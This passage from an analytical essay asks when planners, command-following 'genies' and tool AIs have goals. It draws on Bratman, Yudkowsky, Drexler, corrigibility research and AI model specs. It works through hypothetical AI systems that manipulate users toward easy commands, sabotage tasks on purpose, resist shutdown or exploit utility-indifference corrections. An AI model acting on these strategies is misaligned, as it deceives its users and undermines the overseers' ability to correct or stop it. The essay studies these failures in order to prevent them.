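A system may be pursuing a goal even if it doesn't respond when its plan is blocked. A sailor asleep below deck doesn't react when the wind changes, though he still means to reach port. A lack of response is therefore good evidence that a system isn't pursuing a goal only if the system could have detected the block and had some means of responding. With A*, we can also read the code, which has no instructions to run after it returns the route.

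### A plan on paper and a plan someone has

The philosopher Michael Bratman's work on intention explains why blocking a plan should matter to someone who has one. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) points out that "plan" can mean either an abstract structure, such as a rule that matches actions to circumstances, or the state of mind of having a plan. A* produces a plan in the first sense.

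The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes intentions in Bratman's later theory as "conduct-controlling pro-attitudes" that we tend to keep without reconsidering and use as starting points for working out means. Intentions also have to be consistent with each other. Someone can want to play basketball today and want to finish a paper today, knowing that there isn't time for both, but it would be irrational to intend both. A* can compute a route to the hospital and then one to the airport without conflict, because the program hasn't adopted either.

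*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) turned this theory into a design for an artificial agent. The agent has a library of plans it knows, like recipes, and a separate store of plans it has adopted. AI planners of the time typically built a whole plan before anyone carried it out, assuming the world would stay the same. But deliberation takes time, and the world may change in the meantime. An agent that has committed to a plan has less to think about. For example, someone who has decided to buy a book and pay in cash can dismiss the option of spending all her cash at lunch. The commitment can't be absolute, so the design includes a mechanism that makes the agent reconsider its plan when something important enough comes up.

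If the agent learns that one of her plans won't work, and it was a means to something she still intends, she looks for another means to fill the gap in her larger plan. Otherwise, the desire behind the abandoned plan may lead her to think again when an opportunity arises. Lecture notes by Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) list the same tendency as a mark of intention in software agents, which track whether their attempts succeed and are inclined to try again if they fail. Cohen and Levesque's *Intention is choice with commitment* defines an agent's commitment by the conditions under which it can drop its goals, and the search algorithm A* drops its goal as soon as it returns a route.

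Bratman's standard for intention is too strict to be a test for all pursuit, as one of his own examples shows. A man plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and tries to hit a target in each. He knows the games are linked so that he can't hit both. It still makes sense to try for both, because that improves his chance of hitting one. But if he intended to hit each target, his intentions would conflict with what he knows. Bratman concludes that the player can try to hit a target, and even hit it intentionally, without intending to hit it. So a system might pursue a goal without having an intention in Bratman's sense.

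Some philosophers don't accept that intentions are a separate kind of state. Sinhababu's *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything* defends the view that they are pairs of desires and beliefs. The verdict on A* is the same either way, because the player adjusts his aim as he watches the screen, while the A* program doesn't adjust anything on the road.

### Selecting an option and controlling a process

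Abram Demski draws a similar distinction in *Selection vs Control* (2019), arguing that people use the word "optimiser" for two different things. A *selection* process can try an option, get feedback on how good it is and then try another, and only its final choice matters. A *control* process, such as the guidance system of a heat-seeking missile, follows a single path on which every step affects what it can do next.

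A* can consider the route through the market without using any of the driver's petrol, so it is a selection process. Live guidance is a control process, because once the car has turned towards the market, the program has to work from the car's new position.

Selection and control also have different standards of success. A selection process does well if it chooses the best option according to its model, but we judge a control process by what happens in the world. If the map doesn't show that a bridge is closed, A* can choose the best route on the map and the driver will still end up at a barrier.

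Neither kind of process requires the other. A thermostat controls the temperature of a room without searching through options, and Demski describes plants as achieving complicated goals in complicated environments with no apparent target represented inside them. A chess program uses both. It plays one real game in which every move counts, and it chooses each move by searching through many imaginary games. Demski says that putting a search inside a controller is the best way we know to build a powerful controller. Perhaps planning is so easy to mistake for pursuing a goal because the most impressive machines that pursue goals also plan.

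Demski regards selection and control as loose clusters and considers whether they are two ways of analysing the same system. We can analyse A* as a controller by asking how well its routes work on real roads, but this analysis doesn't give the program any way to respond when a route fails.

### The case that the danger is in the plan

Some researchers think that focusing on the planner's state misses the danger. In a long written debate with Ngo in September 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is well known for arguing that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, said that strong search is dangerous in itself. Ngo asked about a system that writes plans down for people to read but doesn't carry them out. Yudkowsky asked in reply what criterion the system would use to choose those plans, and why it should matter that its output passes through people before it has an effect. If a superintelligence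 designs nanomachines, he saw no obvious difference in safety between it sending the DNA sequences straight to a laboratory and people retyping them into an email.

Yudkowsky also described a case with no mind or desires in it, a malfunctioning time machine whose outputs always lead to more paperclips. If one possible output would lead to nanomachines that kill the programmers, and this would result in more paperclips, that would be "a fact about reality, not a fact about paperclip maximizers". A process that reliably finds outputs leading to more paperclips could find that one. On this view, instrumental convergence applies to plans as well as to agents, because the best plan for making paperclips may include steps to gain resources and prevent interference, whatever produced the plan.

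Ngo then proposed the narrower case of a planner that receives a description of an imaginary situation and returns a plan that would work there. He thought this differed from an agent trying to achieve something in its own situation. Yudkowsky agreed that such a design made sense and might be somewhat safer, but he argued that the same planner would become dangerous, without any internal change, if someone gave it a description of the real world. He concluded that the danger had been in "the structure of planning" all along. Nate Soares, who moderated the conversation, expected some readers to object that describing a plan is different from executing it. Yudkowsky accepted the difference, but said the planner was "only one line of outer shell command away" from the dangerous kind of system.

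Yudkowsky accepted that some planners are very safe, such as a one-line program that prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!" A plan that could actually save the world would be hard to find, and a system that found one would have to understand a great deal about the world and work out accurately which actions would succeed. Ngo asked whether training could produce a system that spends 99% of its time on the task and 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan. Yudkowsky answered that a system designing nanotechnology is lethal if it spends 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators.

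*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022), by the pseudonymous writer Veedrac, makes a related case with a story about an imaginary language model that has no wants or memory and can't think coherently for longer than the equivalent of about ten seconds. A user asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model returns a short script that prompts the model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to implement each idea, and runs the code.

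The model produced the script because it was good at answering questions and this was a good answer. In the story the user doesn't run the script, but Veedrac imagines what could happen if they did. It might crash, or place a dozen orders for paperclips. Or one of its programs might detect that the others are badly coordinated and start to organise them, until the whole collection is improving itself and acquiring computers. This system would be extremely dangerous, even though the model at its centre never wanted anything.

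### Harmful plans and planners that want something

These arguments give good reason to believe that a plan can be dangerous no matter what produced it, and that a planner may need only a small change to become an agent. Neither point implies that the planner wants anyone to carry out its plan. A library that contains instructions for making a poison has no interest in whether anyone follows them.

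Veedrac's story supports this distinction. When the user declines to run the script, nothing happens, and Veedrac remarks that declining would be harder if an intelligent agent were trying to get the user to run it. This is the blocked-plan test, and the model shows no sign of pursuit. The programs that might result from running the script very likely would. So the story is about how a system that doesn't pursue a goal could produce one that does.

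Whether the planner wants something affects what we should expect it to do. A planner that only produces dangerous plans does no harm unless somebody carries them out, while one that wants a result may hide its plans, argue for them or look for another way to act. Yudkowsky would presumably answer that people can't check a plan they aren't clever enough to have found, and that somebody will carry it out anyway. This is a serious argument, but it replaces Bostrom's premise that the AI has a goal of its own with the premise that people will ask for plans to achieve ambitious goals and follow plans they don't understand. That premise needs evidence too, though it doesn't seem far-fetched.

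A commenter on *Optimality is the tiger and agents are its teeth* objects that the essay treats agency and optimisation power as independent, which the commenter thinks is false on any reasonable definition of the two. The objection has some merit, because in a changing world, a system that can't respond to failure will miss many goals that a less clever but more persistent system would reach. Veedrac's model does no more than supply good answers until the script starts running its suggestions and using the results.

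### Planners that act, budget and try again

Some planners act on the world while they are still planning. For example, a route planner might be able to buy traffic reports and point roadside cameras at a junction. If one camera is broken and it tries another, it is pursuing the goal of getting traffic data. Yudkowsky gave this kind of activity as one reason to think an AI scientist would be more dangerous than an AI that proves theorems. To design an experiment, an AI has to search for a set-up whose results will distinguish between hypotheses, and that is already planning to cause something in the world. He thought an AI that only studied data it had no part in producing might be less dangerous. The route planner still does nothing if a bridge on the route closes after it has returned its plan, so its pursuit ends when the plan is ready.

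Planners may also manage their own computing time. Demski points out that a clever search algorithm is in one respect a controller, because it can't get back the processing time it uses to evaluate an option, so each choice of what to evaluate next matters. Some algorithms build a model of which options are likely to be good and could use it to plan which ones to test. Such an algorithm controls its own search. If it could also rent more servers, it would be acquiring resources in the outside world to find a better route, and an engineer would want to know what limits its spending.

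The largest change comes from putting the planner in a loop. The program reads the car's position, runs A*, gives the driver the next direction, and repeats this until the car arrives or the driver cancels. A programmer could write a basic version in a few lines without altering A*. Engineers also added monitoring and replanning to early AI planners, although Bratman and colleagues note that these programs were still designed as if the world would not change while they replanned.

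The blocked-plan test gives these results for the route planners (the last has the routine, described earlier, that tries to increase the number of trips people take):

| System | The bridge closes | The driver presses "cancel" |
|---|---|---|
| A*, run once | No response | No response, since the search is over |
| A* with traffic cameras | No response once it has returned a route | No response, since the search is over |
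| A* in a loop (live guidance) | Finds another route | Stops |
| Live guidance plus the trip-promoting routine | Finds another route | Stops, then sends notifications to prompt another trip |

From the third row on, pursuit comes in degrees. A loop can check the car's position every second or every ten minutes. It can handle only closed roads, or flat tyres as well, and it can give up after one failure or after fifty. But the first two rows differ from the third in kind. If nothing that happens after the planner returns its route can affect what it does, it has no persistence towards the destination, and a faster search wouldn't change that. To persist, the planner needs feedback from the world and a rule for using it to try again. To have a standing goal, it also needs something that keeps the goal in place after the task ends.

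Yudkowsky is right that a planner can be very close in design to a system that pursues a goal, but the two can still behave differently. A few lines of code can make the difference between a program that ignores a closed bridge and one that finds a way around it.

A planner can also be part of a larger system that pursues the goal. Yudkowsky made a similar point that a cat's visual cortex may do little more than recognise patterns, but the whole cat finds ways to catch the mouse. If a bridge closes, a driver using an A* program will still get to the hospital, because the driver will ask the program for another route.

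### Language models that write plans

Suppose a company asks a language model how to move its website to a new host. The model writes a list of twelve steps, and the computation ends. If the company then abandons the project, the model does nothing about it, because it is no longer running.

Developers now routinely place such models inside programs that carry out each step, return any errors to the model and prompt it for the next step. If the old host rejects a password, the model receives the error and may suggest another way to get the files. Coding agents now work much like the script in Veedrac's 2022 cautionary tale, which requested code from a model and ran whatever came back, though they usually have more checks. The same model can fail the blocked-plan test in a chat window and pass it inside one of these programs, with no change to its weights. Anyone who claims that "the model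 pursues goals" therefore has to specify which program is running it.

In the 2021 conversation, Ngo cited GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, as some evidence that a system can reason without being very agentic. GPT-3 drifted off task when it ran for a long time. Newer models stay on task for far longer, so this evidence is now weaker. The improvement comes partly from the models and partly from the surrounding programs, which keep calling them until the task is done.

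The blocked-plan test also has a weakness when applied to language models. Unlike A*, a language model can word a plan so that the reader is more likely to follow it. As Yudkowsky pointed out, if people select a system for producing plans they approve of, it is still searching for outputs that lead to a particular result, their approval. Any pursuit of that kind would happen before anyone could block the plan.

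A better test would be to tell the model about the block in advance. In half of the trials, the instructions could say that the plan is an exercise that nobody will carry out, and in the other half that a sceptical manager will decide whether to go ahead. Some differences between the plans would be expected, since a good assistant writes differently for different readers. But if the model listed the risks in the exercise and left them out for the manager, that would be evidence that it was trying to get the plan carried out.

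## Whether a command-executing system has a standing goal

A planner that only returns a plan is finished once the plan exists, but a *genie* also carries the plan out. In chapter 10 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes a genie as a system that receives a high-level command, executes it and then waits for the next one. He contrasts it with a *sovereign*, which has an open-ended mandate to act in the world for broad, long-range objectives.

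A genie therefore seems to have the goals it is given but no standing goal. But the definition covers only what the system does, and a system with a standing goal might do the same things. Bostrom imagined a sovereign whose final goal is to obey the spirit of the commands that people would have given a genie, and such a sovereign would look much like a genie from the outside.

### Two genies that wait for commands

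Suppose a household genie gets one command every morning for ten days. Some commands are hard, such as getting a table that evening at the most popular restaurant in town, and others are easy, such as ordering a pizza. The genie succeeds at 90% of hard commands and 99% of easy ones.

Let $S_t$ be 1 if the genie satisfies the command of day $t$, and 0 if it doesn't. A *task-by-task genie* takes up each command as a temporary goal and has no goal in between:

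$$U_{\text{now}} = \begin{cases} S_t & \text{while the command of day } t \text{ is in force} \\ 0 & \text{between commands} \end{cases}$$

A *standing-goal genie* has the same goal for all ten days, which is that commands be satisfied:

$$U = S_1 + S_2 + \dots + S_{10}$$

(Strictly, a utility of zero between commands makes every action equally good, so the engineers have to add a separate instruction to do nothing.)

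On most days the two genies make the same choices. On day $t$, the standing-goal genie picks the action $a$ that maximises

$$P(S_t = 1 \mid a) + \sum_{k>t} P(S_k = 1 \mid a)$$

The task-by-task genie considers only the first term. If nothing a genie does today can affect which commands come later or how well they go, the second term is the same for every action, so both genies choose alike. An engineer who tests her genie only on isolated tasks therefore can't tell which kind she has built.

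### What ten commands are worth

The standing-goal genie has 9 expected successes from ten hard commands and 9.9 from ten easy ones. It therefore gains 0.9 if it can steer its user from the hard commands to the easy ones, perhaps by exaggerating how slow the service is at the restaurant.

That is enough to make it neglect a command. Suppose an hour of persuasion on the first day would make the other nine commands easy, raising the chance of success on each from 90% to 99%. The genie would gain 9 × 0.09, or 0.81, expected successes on those days, so the persuasion would be worthwhile even if it cut the first day's chance of success from 90% to 10%, a loss of 0.8. The genie might also botch the first booking on purpose, in the hope of putting the user off restaurants for good. This isn't quite worthwhile over ten days, when it yields 8.91 expected successes instead of 9, but it is over twelve,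 when it yields 10.89 instead of 10.8.

Shutdown matters more, because the genie loses 4.5 expected successes if the user switches it off after five days of hard commands and the other five days would have been hard too. Between commands, the task-by-task genie has no stake in either matter, because its utility is zero whether the next request is for a pizza, is for a restaurant, or never comes.

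How much the standing-goal genie minds being switched off depends on exactly what its goal is, and "that commands be satisfied" is ambiguous. Here are three versions, with the expected result of each course of events:

| Standing goal | Ten hard commands | Ten easy commands | Five hard commands, then off |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many satisfied commands as possible | 9 | 9.9 | 4.5 |
| As few failed commands as possible | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
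| As high a share of satisfied commands as possible | 90% | 99% | 90% |

All three versions favour easy commands, but only the first always favours staying on. A genie that minimises failures would do best if nobody ever gave it a command, so it has a reason to get itself switched off. A genie that maximises its share of successes has no reason at the start to seek or avoid shutdown. After five successes in a row, its share is 100%, but it expects 95% if it continues with hard commands, so it would rather stop. A standing goal about commands is therefore not enough to predict that a genie will resist shutdown. The prediction that it will influence its user seems more robust.

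### What can go wrong within one command

The task-by-task genie can still do a great deal of harm during a single task, for example by taking a command too literally. If told to book a table at the most popular restaurant, it may choose the burger bar in the railway station because that serves the most meals. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to clean up his desktop and loses all his files.

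*Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter, notes that it would be nice if a genie tried to obey the user's intentions instead of the exact words. Bostrom thought such a genie would not be far from a sovereign, since it would need a good grasp of what the user wants in general. He also suggested a genie could predict the results of a command and ask for confirmation first, which would catch the burger bar case. But a genie with a standing goal could also use its description of the results to influence the user.

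The other fault is excessive execution. The genie could raise its chance of getting a table from, say, 90% to 98% by phoning the restaurant, pretending to be several other guests and cancelling their bookings, and nothing in $S_t$ counts against this.

The task-by-task genie also has a reason to stay on until it has the table. If the user switches it off at noon, its chance of success drops from 90% to zero, and the same happens if she changes her mind and wants a pizza instead. Its reason to resist either lasts only as long as the command, but a few hours may be enough to do permanent damage. A command like "Keep this house clean for the next ten years" gives the genie a temporary goal with nearly all the drawbacks of a standing one.

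### Making the genie indifferent

Armstrong proposed *utility indifference* in 2010. The idea is to add a correction to an agent's utility function so that the agent expects the same utility whether or not some event happens. If the event is that the user presses the off switch, the corrected utility is

$$U' = \begin{cases} U & \text{if nobody presses} \\ U + \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{no press}] - \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{press}] & \text{if the user presses} \end{cases}$$

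After five days of hard commands, the correction for the standing-goal genie is 4.5. The genie gets 4.5 on average if it stays on and 4.5 if the user switches it off, so it has no reason to interfere with the switch.

The same method works on steering. If the genie gets an extra 0.09 for every hard command, whether or not it succeeds, then a hard command is worth as much to it as an easy one. With a correction for every way it might influence later days, it could improve only its success today, so it would choose just as the task-by-task genie does. The task-by-task genie also needs a correction, of 0.9 if the user cancels a hard command at noon.

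Although an indifferent genie has no reason to stop its user from pressing the switch, it also has no reason to help her. It gains nothing by telling her if the switch breaks, or by making sure that a helper program it has written to keep phoning restaurants also stops. Soares, Armstrong and colleagues raised problems of this kind in *Corrigibility* (2015).

They also showed that an agent may gain by controlling when the press happens. Suppose the five remaining commands are equally likely to be all hard, worth 4.5 in total, or all easy, worth 4.95, so the genie expects 4.725. If it can get the user to switch it off exactly when the commands are going to be hard, then "no press" always means easy commands. The correction then gives the genie 4.95 after a press, the same as it gets from the easy commands without one. The correction was meant to make the genie ignore the switch, but it gives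 the genie a reason to influence when the user presses it.

### Going by the user's approval

Paul Christiano, who helped to develop the method of training AI on human feedback, proposed *approval-directed agents* in 2014. At every step, such an agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action after long thought, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Each action is rated separately, so the agent has no running total to protect. A user who thought it over would presumably give low ratings to lying about the restaurant, cancelling strangers' bookings or disabling the switch. An agent that predicted those ratings well would avoid the faults of both genies.

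If a genie maximises the ratings its user actually gives, her approval is an outcome it tries to bring about, and flattery is one way to do so. A genie that instead chooses actions by predicting how she would judge them beforehand has no such reason to flatter her. But engineers can train a system only on ratings that somebody actually gave, and the system may learn to please whoever gives them. Researchers have begun to test this possibility experimentally.

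An overseer also can't sensibly rate what she doesn't understand, such as one line in a very long computer program. Christiano proposed giving her AI assistants to help her judge, which works if the assistants are trustworthy. And an overseer with long-term plans will approve of actions that serve them, so an approval-directed agent may act for months as if it had a standing goal. But the goal would be hers, and the agent would stop serving it when it expected her to change her mind.

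### Limiting the task

Yudkowsky proposes limiting what the commands ask for. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes a plan in which the builders of the first generally capable AIs would give them only goals that are "bounded in space and time" and that a limited effort can satisfy. Such tasks don't require unlimited powers, so the builders could also limit what the AIs can do.

For the household genie, the task might be to book one table for tonight, using at most half an hour of phone calls and £20 in fees. A limit on effort would stop Bostrom's AI from checking its 32 paperclips forever, but it wouldn't stop the genie from getting bookings cancelled, since a fraudulent phone call takes two minutes and costs almost nothing. Arbital's list of open problems for the plan includes how to convey to an AI everything people don't want it to do while finishing a task.

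A system can have limits on each task and still have an unlimited interest in tasks. If the genie's utility is the sum of ten small, well-bounded successes, it still gains 0.9 by steering its user and loses 4.5 when she switches it off halfway. Yudkowsky's plan addresses excess within a command. To prevent influence over the person who gives the commands, the plan must be built on a task-by-task design.

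### Corrigibility as the only goal

*Corrigibility* is an AI's willingness to let people correct it, change it and shut it down. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants this to be the AI's only goal. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) propose building language models and similar systems whose "overriding objective" is to empower designated people to guide, correct and control them.

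This is openly a standing goal. Harms argues that the trouble comes from the other goals. A genie that cares about both satisfied commands and corrigibility has to weigh 4.5 lost successes against the user's wish to switch it off, and it might weigh them wrongly. In *0. CAST*, his overview of the strategy, he writes that training for corrigibility as one of many desirable properties is likely a bad idea. A genie that cares only about corrigibility has nothing to weigh against the user's wish. It books the table because carrying out her command is part of leaving her in control.

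The content of the goal is hard to get exactly right. Suppose engineers defined it as the number of days on which the user can correct the genie. If she switches the genie off after five days out of ten, it loses the other five, so this goal gives it a reason to resist shutdown much like the one it was supposed to remove. A better version would have to count a shutdown she asked for as a success.

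It would also have to distinguish informing her from manipulating her. "That place is usually full on Fridays" may be useful advice or the first step in steering her towards ten days of pizza, and nobody has a definition that reliably distinguishes the two. There is little evidence on whether training could produce the right goal. According to the summary of an October 2025 interview with Harms, essentially no empirical work, such as benchmarks, training runs or papers testing the idea, had followed his proposal.

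### The rules that OpenAI and Microsoft have written

Among systems in wide use, language models trained to follow instructions most resemble genies, especially those that can run programs, buy things and send messages. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec reads mostly like a description of a task-by-task genie. Under the heading "No other objectives", it allows the assistant to pursue only goals that follow from the applicable instructions, and rules out additional goals such as self-preservation, evading shutdown and gathering resources. It also forbids some steering of users, such as pushing the paid plan when a user who is short of money asks about upgrading from the free one.

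As an exception, the clause lets the assistant consider things like self-preservation if doing so is "strictly instrumental" to following the *chain of command*, OpenAI's order of precedence among instructions from the company, developers and users. This covers at most what a task-by-task genie needs to finish today's task, but it also lets a standing-goal genie try to stay on, since that is instrumental to following five more days of commands. The exception is therefore narrow only if the model isn't pursuing obedience as a standing goal.

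Other rules in the 2025 Spec partly close this gap. Any grant of autonomy must include a "shutdown timer", after which the assistant stops until somebody confirms a new scope. Acquiring resources requires explicit authorisation. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London, and the assistant first proposes a budget of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours. These limits make the request close to a bounded task in Yudkowsky's sense.

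OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) added that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The company called faithfulness "the foundation of this approach", as quoted in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The reason, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address.

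A value that applies in every conversation could be a standing goal or a standing rule. Someone who keeps her promises doesn't make easy ones just so that she can keep more of them. Similarly, a genie with the rule "be faithful to the command you have now" gains nothing by steering its user, while a genie that tries to bring about as much faithful service as possible gains 0.9. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes the five values as deontological principles, meaning rules about how to act, which fits the more reassuring reading that they are standing rules.

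The passages he quotes warn that a model that follows instructions only literally, or aims at immediate approval, fails in cases nobody anticipated. They also warn that a model that privately decides what somebody "really" wants undermines that person's agency. So if a user is about to send an angry email, the model may point out that she could regret it, but it shouldn't treat its forecast of her regret as her decision. Christiano's agent, by contrast, would act on a forecast of her considered judgment.

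The new Spec also requires more than indifference. In Mowshowitz's summary, the model should actively support correction and shutdown, flag any sign that oversight has broken down, and not get round a restriction by delegating the forbidden step. An agent that followed these rules would report the broken switch and wouldn't leave a helper program running.

*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company admits its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec. In October 2026 OpenAI also reported cases in which its agents had read routine instructions too broadly. A genie that carries out one task at a time can make the same mistake, so these cases are not by themselves evidence of a standing goal.

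Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (Reuters, 2026) presents the draft as part of a growing concern in the industry about control of future AI. The 37-page draft is meant to guide development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). It requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026).

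That last rule works as intended for a task-by-task genie, which gives up the fraudulent phone calls and accepts a 90% chance of a table instead of 98%. But a standing-goal genie that can cheat expects 9.8 successes from ten hard commands, and would gain only 0.1 by steering its user to easy ones. If it has to play fair, steering gains it 0.9. So a ban on dishonest execution gives a standing-goal genie more reason to influence its user, unless the ban covers that influence too.

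A developer who wants to know which genie she has could give the system a series of tasks and let it advise the user on what to request next. Each time, the request that is easier for the system should be worse for the user, because otherwise she couldn't distinguish steering from good advice. In half the trials, she would tell the system that a different model will carry out the later requests. If the system recommends the easier request mainly when it expects to do the work itself, it probably has a goal about its own future record of satisfying commands. If it recommends the easier request equally often in both halves, it might just give bad advice, or it might have the broader standing goal that commands be satisfied, no matter by whom.

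## Tool and service designs that offer ability without goals

A genie carries out its own plans, so its designers have to consider what it might want between commands. Other designers try to avoid this problem by building *tools*, which return an answer, plan or product and aren't meant to act on goals of their own.

### A map service for every question

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, published in 2012, Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained why he wouldn't recommend donations to the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's research group. He objected that the group seemed to ignore the difference between tools and agents. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A driver who doesn't like that route can change the settings and get another. Google Maps has no overall quantity to maximise,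 so it has no reason to trick the driver.

Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs with two steps. Both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the existing data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool displays it with its likely effects and some alternatives. Karnofsky thought that programmers could separate the two steps in nearly all software, and so choose which second step to write. IBM's Watson, which answered questions aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could just as easily list its top answers with a score for each.

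He also distinguished his tool from the "oracle" of earlier discussions, which people imagined as an agent locked in a box. A tool might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first, but Karnofsky thought it was a category error to say that it wanted anything. On the ability reading, his first step is enough for intelligence, so he was in effect denying that an intelligent system must have goals.

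Some people had told him that a tool would need to act to collect data. He answered that the tool could treat its data as fixed and recommend what else to collect, and that people could gradually let it collect more data by itself as testing showed this to be safe.

Yudkowsky's reply focused on the display step. Google Maps can show a route because drivers already understand roads. But if a chess computer recommends moving a pawn, the full explanation is a tree of billions of possible move sequences. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may have no way to check that the protein will fold as predicted. The tool then has to select an explanation, and somebody has to specify what makes one explanation better than another. If the criterion is how good the result will be, a false explanation that gets the user to follow the plan may score higher than a true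 one. Yudkowsky concluded that "just make suggestions" was only an English phrase, and that building a safe tool would take much the same skills as building a safe agent.

This is a good objection to tools whose answers people can't check. A program that selects words for their effect on a reader is pursuing a goal, at least until it prints them, but a program that lists roads and travel times in a fixed format isn't. Karnofsky's distinction therefore works best for answers people can check, and worst for the superhuman plans that would make such a tool most valuable.

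### Many bounded services

Drexler extended the idea from one tool to many in his model, *comprehensive AI services*. Its systems perform bounded tasks with limited time and resources, and together they can do anything that a single superintelligent agent could. One of the services is developing new services, so AI can speed up AI research without any system rewriting itself. Some of the products are agents, built for jobs such as driving a car.

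Drexler gives the example of an engineering design system. One component discusses with the customer what to build, and another turns the conversation into technical specifications. A third generates candidate designs, simulates them and scores them against the specifications. People and other AI systems then review the results before anyone builds anything. No component has the task of improving itself or bringing about some state of the world. As with Drexler's translation example, developers who select for performance would tend to remove any effort the components spend on anything outside their tasks.

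In another example, Drexler responds to the worry that a superintelligence told to cure cancer might steal resources and kidnap people to experiment on. He doubts that developers would ever treat cancer research as a single task. It includes laboratory technique, modelling, funding decisions and clinical trials, and the law already requires human oversight of some of these. He also argues that oversight needn't slow basic AI research much, because people can set the research's aims and monitor it without taking part in every step.

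### Advice that gains nothing by persuasion

An advisory service can still affect the world through the people who follow its advice. Drexler's answer is to change what developers optimise the advice for. Let $p$ be the probability that the user follows a piece of advice, $V$ the expected result if she does, and $V_0$ the expected result if she doesn't. A system that optimises its advice for results maximises

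$$pV + (1-p)V_0$$

An AI adviser that maximises the expected result can raise it by persuading the user, which increases $p$, the probability that she follows the advice. Drexler proposes that the adviser maximise only $V$, the result if she follows the advice.

Suppose a householder asks how to cut her heating bill, and she saves nothing if she ignores the answer:

| Advice | Chance she follows it | Saving if she does | Expected saving |
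|---|---|---|---|
| Insulate the loft, described honestly | 40% | £300 | £120 |
| Insulate the loft, with no mention of the mess | 95% | £300 | £285 |
| Buy a better thermostat, described honestly | 90% | £200 | £180 |

A system that optimises for results chooses the misleading description. A system that maximises $V$ also recommends the loft, but it gives both descriptions the same score of £300. Since that score rewards neither misleading her nor being honest, the system's developers also need a standard of accuracy. Drexler suggests that the system should offer several options with their costs, benefits and risks, and let the user choose.

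The method also depends on how developers measure the saving. Suppose half the customers have leaky lofts and would save £500 by following the advice, while the other half would save £100. The average saving would be £300 if everyone followed it. But if developers count only the customers who did follow it, wording that appeals just to the owners of leaky lofts scores £500. The system can then score higher by influencing who follows the advice, which is what Drexler wanted to avoid. To prevent this, developers have to estimate what would happen if a given customer followed the advice, whether or not she is likely to.

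Drexler worries that even with the right measure, competition for users may make the systems with the most seductive advice the most popular, much as false news stories can attract the most attention. Even if a developer leaves persuasion out of the training objective, customers may still select for it when they choose between products.

### Ngo's objections and the arrival of language models

Ngo summed up his doubts about Drexler's model as a dilemma in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He argued that more powerful services are harder to make safe, but weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a single agent.

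He pointed out that many tasks don't divide neatly. While writing his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went. He couldn't see how to split that work between a service that understands ideas and another that writes essays. Some system would also have to coordinate the services. That system would need broad knowledge and enough time to carry out and monitor long plans, so it could have a dangerous goal even if every service under it was bounded.

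Ngo also expected companies to remove people from the process. When a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI's strategic advice, the company has little reason to keep her. The combined system might then get an unbounded goal such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler had warned about such corporations himself and, according to Ngo, considered them more relevant than other threats. Ngo thought that a superintelligence made of services would be significantly less likely than a unified agent to cause an existential catastrophe.

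Drexler reviewed his report after OpenAI released GPT-4. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but one language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He accepted that this significantly weakened his argument that a unified general system would be more complex than a collection of services. He also thought general agents were easier to build than he had assumed.

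Language models gave him evidence in both directions about the relation between ability and goals. They had learned a great deal about the world by predicting text, without acting in it or striving for anything. But the same models could readily play an agent with almost any goal, including world conquest, if someone prompted them to.

### A scientist that only estimates probabilities

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to build a general system that doesn't play such parts. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call their design *Scientist AI*. They argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, *affordances* (the actions open to a system) and goal-directedness. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and it could only report probabilities.

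The design has two parts. A *world model* proposes theories about what caused the data, and an *inference machine* uses the theories to answer questions. The weight of a theory $T$, given data $D$, depends on how well it predicts the data and on how short it is:

$$P(T \mid D) \;\propto\; 2^{-L(T)}\,P(D \mid T)$$

As in Legg and Hutter's measure, each extra bit of length $L(T)$ halves the weight. The probability of an answer $Y$ to a question $X$ is then the average over all theories:

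$$P(Y \mid X, D) = \sum_T P(T \mid D)\,P(Y \mid X, T)$$

For example, suppose two theories explain the results of a drug trial equally well. The drug harms 1% of patients under the first theory and 40% under the second, which takes one more bit to state. The theories get weights of 2/3 and 1/3, so the estimated risk is 14%. A system that used only the simpler theory would report 1%.

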